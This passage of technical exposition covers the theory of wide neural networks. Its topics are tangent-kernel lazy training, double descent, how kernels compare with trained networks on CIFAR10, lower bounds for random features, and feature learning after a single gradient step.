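Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler give all weights variance 1 and divide each layer's sum by the square root of its number of inputs. The standard parameterisation leaves the sum undivided and draws the weights with variance one over that number. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) shows that both lead to lazy training if the step size is below a threshold. In the standard parameterisation, that threshold is inversely proportional to the width. Steps above the threshold can take even a wide network out of the lazy regime.

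The scale 1/N, known as the mean-field parameterisation, preserves feature learning in two-layer networks but doesn't extend directly to deeper ones. Chizat and colleagues point out that very wide networks with more than two layers essentially need the standard starting variance to keep the initial gradients from vanishing or exploding, at least when the weights are independent with mean zero. The maximal-update parameterisation of Yang and Hu addresses this by shrinking the output layer further and setting the learning rate separately for each layer, so the hidden features keep changing at any width.

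### What carries over from the frozen model

The minimum-norm result for linear regression applies to the change in the weights, p − p₀, which starts at zero. Gradient descent on the linearised network therefore reaches the smallest change that fits every label. Write K for the tangent kernel matrix on the training inputs, k(x) for the kernel values between x and those inputs, and f₀ for the network's initial output. The prediction is

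f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀(X)),

where f₀(X) lists the initial outputs on the training inputs. The kernel fits the gap between the labels and the initial output, so the initial output cancels exactly at the training points. Elsewhere it cancels only as far as the kernel can predict it from its values at those points.

With the scale 1/√N, the initial output is a random function whose size doesn't shrink as the network widens. In the sphere example with n = 3d and noise variance 0.25, it doubles the error of an infinitely wide network, adding about 0.13. Of that, 0.09 comes from the nonlinear part of the initial output, which the kernel can't learn to cancel.

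There are several ways to remove the term that comes from the network's initial output. One can subtract the initial output throughout training, start the neurons in pairs with equal first-layer weights and opposite output weights, or average many networks. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) instead multiplies the output by a small constant, which its proof that wide networks are equivalent to tangent-kernel regression requires. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) derives a corresponding predictor for classification, which also includes the initial output.

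In kernel ridge regression with the tangent kernel, the ridge penalty corresponds to a penalty on ‖p − p₀‖², the squared distance from the starting weights. Ordinary weight decay penalises ‖p‖² instead, and this can take even a very wide network out of the lazy regime.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues prove that, for a fixed dataset, the difference between the network and its linearised version at any point in training shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. In an experiment with 128 handwritten digits, the relative change in the weights fell at that rate in the first and last layers, and like one over the width in the hidden layers. A wide residual network with 1,024 channels also stayed close to its linearised version when both were trained on all of CIFAR10. But the difference grows with the number of examples, so a width large enough for 128 images may not be enough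 for 50,000.

Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, doubt that the equivalence holds well in practice. Adding a layer changed the network's prediction error differently from the kernel's. A kernel that ignores training also predicted almost as well as the tangent kernel. The first result is the stronger objection, because two kernels can have similar errors without contradicting the theorem.

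### Double descent when every layer trains

After their random-feature experiments, Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal trained all the weights of two-layer networks. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* reports results for networks with ten outputs trained on 4,000 MNIST images. A network with H hidden neurons has 785H + 10(H + 1) weights, including constant terms. The test error peaked near 40,000 weights, which is the number of training images times the number of classes.

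The peak is at only about 50 neurons. With a frozen first layer it would be at 4,000 neurons, because each output would have just one adjustable weight per neuron. The linearised network has as many features as the full network has weights, so counting tangent features gives the right location for the peak. This agreement doesn't show that the networks were lazy, since 50 neurons is far from the wide limit.

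Most of these networks below the threshold started from the trained weights of smaller ones, the procedure that Sa-Couto and colleagues later criticised. The paper also includes an MNIST experiment in which the networks started from fresh random weights at every width. The errors varied much more between runs, but the double descent was still visible.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in deep networks, including residual networks on images and transformers on translation. They varied the number of channels in an 18-layer residual network and trained each version for 4,000 passes through the data. On CIFAR10 with correct labels, the test error levelled off near the threshold without peaking. Replacing a share of the labels with wrong ones turned this plateau into a peak. On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes, the peak appeared even with correct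 labels. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute such peaks to a mismatch between the model and the target, the same cause as in random-feature models with noiseless labels.

In these experiments, the position of the peak depended on the training procedure as well as the number of weights. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define the effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a procedure can fit with almost no training error. They expect unusual behaviour when this number is close to n, but they call the hypothesis informal, partly because it doesn't specify how close the number must be. For random features trained to convergence, the effective model complexity is N. For deep networks, it also depends on the labels and the training time, and one has to measure it by training.

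The definition does account for several observations:

- Adding label noise or artificially varied copies of the images makes the data harder to fit, and the peak moved to larger networks.
- Longer training raises the effective complexity. With noisy labels, the test error of a large network fell, rose and fell again during a single training run.
- More data moves the peak towards larger models. Some transformers translated worse after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000.

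Early stopping usually removed the peak, as it does with fixed features, but a peak remained for residual networks on CIFAR100 with correct labels.

Recent tests on small networks give mixed results on double descent. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) trained networks of width 8 to 1,024 on 10,000 MNIST images. Test accuracy rose from 89.7% at width 8 to 96.7% at width 128 and then stayed almost level, with no dip. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) varied a single hidden layer from 2 to 10,000 neurons and found only the second descent, because ten neurons or fewer were enough to fit every training set. In *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026), the test error rose an additional time. Retraining with a learning rate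 of 0.01 for 4,000 passes gave low test errors and restored the usual double descent.

These results don't contradict the earlier ones. MNIST labels contain few mistakes, and the peak in trained networks is narrow, so an experiment that doubles the width at each step can miss it. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* also shows a double-descent curve for an 18-layer residual network.

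Many practical networks may never reach the interpolation threshold. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal estimate that fitting ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand classes, could take a billion weights. Many networks used on ImageNet at the time had fewer.

### How far tangent kernels fall short on images

Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to compute the exact tangent kernel of convolutional networks, and compared these kernels with trained networks on CIFAR10. They left out batch normalisation, weight decay and artificially varied images to keep the comparison fair. The table gives the test accuracy. Pooling means averaging each feature over all positions in the image before the output layer.

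| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best kernel was about 6 percentage points behind the best network. The shallowest networks did worse than their kernels, and without pooling, so did networks with up to six layers.

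*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) made a broader comparison and also found that the result depends on the architecture. Infinitely wide fully connected networks predicted better than finite ones on CIFAR10, even when the finite ones used weight decay and large learning rates. Averaging several finite networks closed this gap, so the gap came mainly from variance due to the random starting weights. Subtracting the initial output also helped the fully connected networks. With convolution and pooling, the trained networks predicted better than the kernels, and averaging increased their lead. Rescaling the pixels in a particular way beforehand brought the best kernels to within 1 or 2 points of the basic trained network.

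The same study found that the last-layer kernel usually predicted better than the tangent kernel on three image datasets, with the ridge tuned for each. Training the earlier layers lazily was thus usually worse than not training them. The sphere model offers a possible explanation, since the tangent kernel has the larger built-in ridge there, which is a disadvantage when labels are clean. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR10 with a last-layer kernel, using modified pooling and mirrored copies of the images. This matched AlexNet, the trained network that drew wide attention in 2012.

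Chizat and colleagues measured a much larger gap by making standard architectures lazy. On CIFAR10, linearising a widened VGG-11, a convolutional network, reduced its test accuracy from 89.7% to 61.7%, and linearising a residual network reduced it from 91.0% to 56.7%. Much of this gap comes from incomplete training, since the linearised networks had fitted only 61% and 55% of their training images. Their tangent kernels have many very small eigenvalues, which make gradient descent slow. Exact kernel regression avoids this problem, so the gap of about 6 points found by Arora and colleagues is a better estimate of how much accuracy the architectures they tested lose when tangent features are fixed.

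The gap between the tangent kernel and trained networks also depends on the target function. In synthetic experiments, *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) found that the kernel matched or outperformed trained networks on smooth targets. On a target that fixed features can't learn efficiently, a two-layer network's test error was four to six orders of magnitude lower than the kernel's.

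Recomputing the tangent kernel after training gives a more direct test of whether the features changed. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) did this for a network that predicts a critical temperature of materials. On one measure, the network's error was 2.11 kelvin. Kernel regression had an error of 2.24 kelvin with the tangent kernel from after training and 21.7 kelvin with the one from before. Linear regression on the network's gradients was therefore nearly as accurate as the network, but only when the gradients were computed after training had changed them.

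## A network whose first layer takes one gradient step

A single gradient step on the first layer can let a network learn functions that random features cannot learn from a similar amount of data. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) proved this for a two-layer network whose first layer is trained for one step and then frozen, after which the output weights are fit by ridge regression. Earlier lower bounds had already shown the limits of models with fixed features.

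### One neuron can be too much for fixed features

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, studied what is needed to reproduce a single ReLU neuron, max(w\*·x + b\*, 0), when x is standard Gaussian. Their first theorem covers features that depend on x only through Wx, where the rows of W are random unit vectors. These include ordinary neurons and deep random networks. The theorem applies when d exceeds some constant and no feature has a root mean square above e^(c′d).

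Under these conditions there is a bias b\*, with |b\*| at most 6d⁴ + 1, that works for every w\* of length d³. With probability exponentially close to 1 over W, any weighted sum of N features whose mean squared error is at most 1/50 must satisfy

N·maxᵢ|aᵢ| ≥ e^(cd)/(200d⁴).

Here c and c′ are universal constants. Either the number of features or the largest weight must therefore grow exponentially with the dimension. (The proof as written supports an error of 1/2,500 instead of 1/50, which does not affect this conclusion.) A second theorem allows features from any distribution, including tangent features and kernels centred on training inputs. But it guarantees only that some w\* of length d³ is hard, and this w\* may depend on the distribution.

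The proof combines about 6d² ReLU neurons with the same weight vector into a wave ψ(w·x). For a random w of length d, any fixed function has an exponentially small correlation with this wave. A sum of features with moderate weights is therefore also nearly uncorrelated with the wave and approximates it with a large error. If the features could reproduce every neuron in the wave accurately, they could also reproduce the wave, so there must be at least one neuron they cannot reproduce accurately.

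The required accuracy is very high. A neuron with weights of length d³ typically has outputs of order d³, so an error of constant size is relatively tiny. For weights of length 1, the bound concerns root-mean-square errors below about 1/(50d³), or 2 × 10⁻⁸ in 100 dimensions. Moderate accuracy is much easier to reach, because a quadratic polynomial captures about 98% of the mean square of a ReLU neuron without a bias, and random features can learn quadratics once N and n are well above d².

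Gradient methods can learn a single neuron directly, although Yehudai and Shamir note that the existing proofs usually leave out the bias. They conclude that theories based on random features cannot fully explain why training works.

### Counting functions instead of weights

Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the condition on the weights was unnecessary. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) confirmed this in *Approximate is Good Enough*, so the number of features alone must be exponential.

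Their method relies on counting dimensions. Suppose the possible targets include M uncorrelated functions, each with power 1. The weighted sums of N features form a space of at most N dimensions, so projecting all M functions onto it preserves a total power of at most N. Averaged over the M functions, the features therefore capture at most a fraction N/M of a target's power. This limit holds however large the output weights are.

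Parity functions are an example. Each is the product of some subset of d inputs, where every input is plus or minus 1. There are 2^d of them, and they are uncorrelated when the inputs are uniformly random. In 30 dimensions, any set of features chosen before seeing the target would need at least 970 million features to reach 10% error on every parity.

Kamath and colleagues obtain the same lower bound on the number of training examples, n, even when the kernel has infinitely many features, because a kernel method's prediction is a weighted sum of n functions, one per training input. Their bound applies to squared error, and they point out that an equally strong bound for classification error would settle a long-standing question in circuit complexity.

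*On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (2021) also studies the minimum width directly. Its lower bounds hold for every symmetric distribution of the first-layer parameters, while its upper bounds use a distribution chosen according to a limit on how steep the target is.

### Quadratic targets with frozen, lazy and trained features

A lower bound for fixed features does not show how much training would help. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, calculated the errors of both kinds of model for a quadratic target xᵀBx, shifted to have mean zero. The inputs are Gaussian, the neurons have quadratic activations and the data are unlimited, so only the width N limits the fit. Write g for N/d and T for (tr B)²/(d‖B‖²), where ‖B‖² is the sum of squared entries. For large d, the errors as shares of the target's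 power are

- 1 − Tg/(1 + g) for random features,
- (1 − g)² + Tg(1 − g) for tangent features with g < 1, and zero for g ≥ 1, and
- the share of the squared eigenvalues of B outside the N largest, for a fully trained network.

In the experiment, d was 450 and B was diagonal, with its diagonal entries drawn from an exponential distribution, which makes T about 1/2. The table gives the errors computed from the formulas. The third column is for first-layer vectors whose covariance is proportional to B. Choosing that covariance requires knowing the target.

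| N/d | Random features | Random features matched to B | Tangent features | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The trained network first fits the eigenvectors of B with the largest eigenvalues. The tangent model, which describes lazy training, fits B along random directions. If the target depends on a single direction, B = uuᵀ, one trained neuron is enough to fit it. With N = d/2, tangent features still fail to fit a quarter of this target, and random features do barely better than predicting a constant.

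The theorem for the trained network assumes that B has no negative eigenvalues and that the output weights are fixed at 1. The trained network's advantage over tangent features disappears at N = d, though Ghorbani and colleagues expect it to persist for higher-degree polynomials.

These results compare widths, not sample sizes. The experiment trained each network on up to 20 million fresh examples (200,000 steps of 100 examples), while the random-feature fits used 500,000. Ba and colleagues keep the number of examples proportional to d, which also allows a comparison of sample sizes.

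### Why the step has nearly rank one

The network is f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x). The first-layer vectors wᵢ start with Gaussian entries of variance 1/d, so their lengths are close to 1. The output weights aᵢ start with variance 1/N, which keeps the initial output near zero and avoids lazy training. The activation σ, such as erf or tanh, has mean zero for Gaussian inputs.

With the output weights held fixed, one gradient step on n examples changes wᵢ to

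wᵢ + ηaᵢ·(1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)) σ′(wᵢ·xⱼ) xⱼ.

Two approximations simplify this expression. The initial output f(xⱼ) is negligible, so the error on each example is almost the label itself. The slope σ′(wᵢ·xⱼ) varies between examples, but its average is μ₁ = E[Gσ(G)], the linear coefficient of the activation. Replacing the slope with this average gives

wᵢ + ημ₁aᵢ·g, where g = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ.

Every neuron therefore moves along the same vector g, by an amount proportional to its output weight. The change in the first layer is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one. The variation in the slopes adds a remainder that behaves much like random noise. Ba and colleagues prove that the remainder's largest singular value is smaller than that of the rank-one part by a factor of about √n, up to logarithmic factors.

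The vector g points towards the linear part of the target. Write this part as bβ·x, with β of length 1. For Gaussian inputs the average of yx is exactly bβ, because the nonlinear part and the noise are uncorrelated with x. With limited data, g also contains sampling noise, and the squared cosine of its angle with β is close to

b²/(b² + (d/n)·E[y²]).

If the target is erf(β·x) and the labels are noiseless, then b² = 0.424 and E[y²] = 0.465. The squared cosine is 0.79 for n = 4d and 0.97 for n = 40d.

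The step must be large enough for this direction to stand out from the random first layer. The new weight matrix has a singular value separate from the rest only if ημ₁‖g‖ exceeds (N/d)^(1/4). For erf neurons with N = 2d and n = 4d, that requires η to be about 2.5 or more. At η = 5, the squared cosine between the corresponding singular vector and β is 0.63. Larger steps bring the squared cosine closer to the limit of 0.79 set by g. The other singular values stay almost unchanged.

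### After a small step

Ba and colleagues distinguish two step sizes. In a small step, η stays constant as the network grows. Each neuron then moves a distance of order 1/√N, and different neurons remain nearly perpendicular.

After the step, they fit the output weights to n new examples, so the features are independent of the examples in the regression. They prove that, for odd activations (σ(−u) = −σ(u)), one can still replace each feature with a linear function of x plus independent noise. This Gaussian equivalent uses the updated first-layer weights, but the model still learns only the linear part of the target. Its error therefore has the same lower bound as before the step, equal to the power of the target's nonlinear part.

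A small step does help with the linear part. Ba and colleagues prove that it lowers the error at any ratios N/d and n/d and for any positive ridge penalty, provided that the activation and the target both have a linear component. The size of the gain is easiest to see with unlimited data. Let m be the share of the linear part that the best combination of the original features misses. After the step, the Gaussian equivalent gives a new share m′ with

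1/m′ − 1 = (1/m − 1)·(1 + (ημ₁b)²·d/N).

The table evaluates this for erf neurons and an erf target with N = 2d.

| Step size η | Missed linear part | Nonlinear floor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random features) | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.040 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.044 |

The factor d/N makes the gain vanish in very wide networks. Ba and colleagues prove that this also happens with limited data. In simulations with 512 dimensions, the errors averaged over 50 runs matched their predictions.

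The Gaussian equivalent remains valid after any fixed number of small steps, but not if the number of steps grows with the network. In one experiment, a ReLU network with N = 2d, trained with η = 0.1, first learned the linear part of its target, a ReLU neuron. After about 30 steps it began to learn the nonlinear part, and the Gaussian formula started to overestimate the error.

Ba and colleagues also trained the first layer of networks with 5,120 neurons on a target made of two ReLU neurons, until the training loss was below 0.001. The neurons moved far from their starting points and lined up with the two target directions. Without the extra factor of 1/√N in the output, they stayed close to where they started, as in lazy training.

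### After a large step

A large step is one where η grows like √N, so each neuron moves a distance comparable to its original length. Neurons that share a large component along g are no longer nearly perpendicular to each other, and the linear-plus-noise description fails.

Suppose that g points almost exactly along β, and write u for β·x. Neuron i then computes σ(wᵢ·x + cᵢu), where cᵢ is proportional to its output weight before the step. On a new input, the terms wᵢ·x behave like independent Gaussian numbers, but u is the same for every neuron. Averaging many neurons with similar values of c therefore gives

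E_v[σ(cu + v)], with v standard Gaussian,

which is a nonlinear function of u alone. The initial output weights are random, so the network contains neurons with many different values of c. Ridge regression can give more weight to those that suit the target.

Let Δ be the smallest mean squared difference between the target and such an average, over all values of c. Ba and colleagues prove that the error after the step is at most

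10Δ + C(√(Δd/n) + d/n),

where C is a constant. The bound requires a bounded activation, a ridge penalty in an intermediate range and n/d above some constant.

For erf neurons and an erf target, averaging erf(cu + v) over v gives erf(cu/√3). Setting c = √3 reproduces the target exactly, so Δ is zero and the error is of order d/n, which falls below the linear floor of 0.040 with enough data. For tanh neurons and a tanh target, the proof shows that the error goes below the linear floor of 0.027, but not that it vanishes.

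The advantage depends on the activation and the target. For softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, Δ is about 0.03, which is above the linear floor of about 0.02, so the bound gives no advantage over a linear model. In simulations, the error did not vanish even after a large step. Ba and colleagues expect that good features usually require more than one step.

### Step sizes in between

Ba and colleagues simulated erf networks with d = 1,024 and N = 2,048, using step sizes from η = 1 to η = √N ≈ 45. They asked whether there is a sharp transition between the two regimes. A rough calculation suggests a series of transitions, one for each degree.

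Let η = N^p with p below 1/2. The shift cᵢu is then small, of order N^(p−1/2), and one can expand σ(wᵢ·x + cᵢu) in powers of it. The term of degree k contributes cᵢᵏuᵏ times the average k-th derivative of σ, divided by k!. Across all examples and neurons, this is another rank-one matrix, whose largest singular value is of order N^(1+k(p−1/2)). The random part of the features has singular values of order √N. The degree-k term therefore stands out when

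p > (k − 1)/(2k).

A quadratic term appears when the step size exceeds N^(1/4), and a cubic term when it exceeds N^(1/3), if the corresponding average derivative is not zero. For N = 2,048, these thresholds are about 7 and 13, ignoring constants. For erf, the quadratic coefficient is zero, so the first nonlinear term of this kind is cubic.

Moniri et al., Cui et al. and others have since studied features with such an added direction. These features still fit the random-feature framework because, once g is fixed, the vectors wᵢ + ημ₁aᵢg are independent draws from a new distribution that is stretched along g. The corresponding kernel has larger eigenvalues for functions of g·x, including nonlinear ones, and we can put the new eigenvalues into the eigenvalue formula for the test error.

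Defilippis and colleagues tested their version of that formula on features of the form tanh((w + sv)·x), where v is a fixed vector with a chosen overlap with the target direction and s is a Gaussian random number drawn for each feature. They used 500 training examples with labels erf(β·x) plus noise of variance 0.1, and varied the number of features and the ridge penalty. The predicted and measured errors agreed closely. The experiment supports the formula for a given v but does not test how well a gradient step finds v.

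### The cost in examples

The target erf(β·x) allows a direct comparison between frozen and trained features. It has only odd polynomial parts: 0.424 of its power is linear, 0.031 is cubic and 0.006 is of degree five. Frozen features learn these parts one degree at a time, in the steps described earlier. For inputs on a high-dimensional sphere, the lowest errors they can reach are:

| Number of examples | Lowest error with frozen features |
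|---|---|
| Well above d, well below d³ | 0.040 |
| Well above d³, well below d⁵ | 0.009 |
| Well above d⁵, well below d⁷ | 0.002 |

With d = 1,024 there are about 180 million cubic patterns. By the counting argument of Kamath and colleagues, no fixed-kernel method can capture more than n/180,000,000 of the cubic part on average from n examples if β is equally likely to point in any direction. With 100,000 examples, this limit is less than 0.06%.

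After one large step, the error is of order d/n. The theorem doesn't give the constant, but if it were 1, reaching an error of 0.009 would take about 114,000 examples for the step and another 114,000 for the ridge regression. Frozen features would need well over 180 million examples to reach the same error. Fitting the frozen model to all 228,000 examples would barely help, since that is still far fewer than the number of cubic patterns.

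The saving comes from the linear part of the target, which reveals the direction β from a number of examples proportional to d. The nonlinear part then depends on a single known variable. If the target has no linear part, as with (β·x)² − 1, the average of yx is zero and g contains only sampling noise, so the first step finds no useful direction. Ba and colleagues note that for some targets gradient descent can take a long time to begin aligning its weights with the right direction, so training time depends on the shape of the target as well as on the number of directions it involves.
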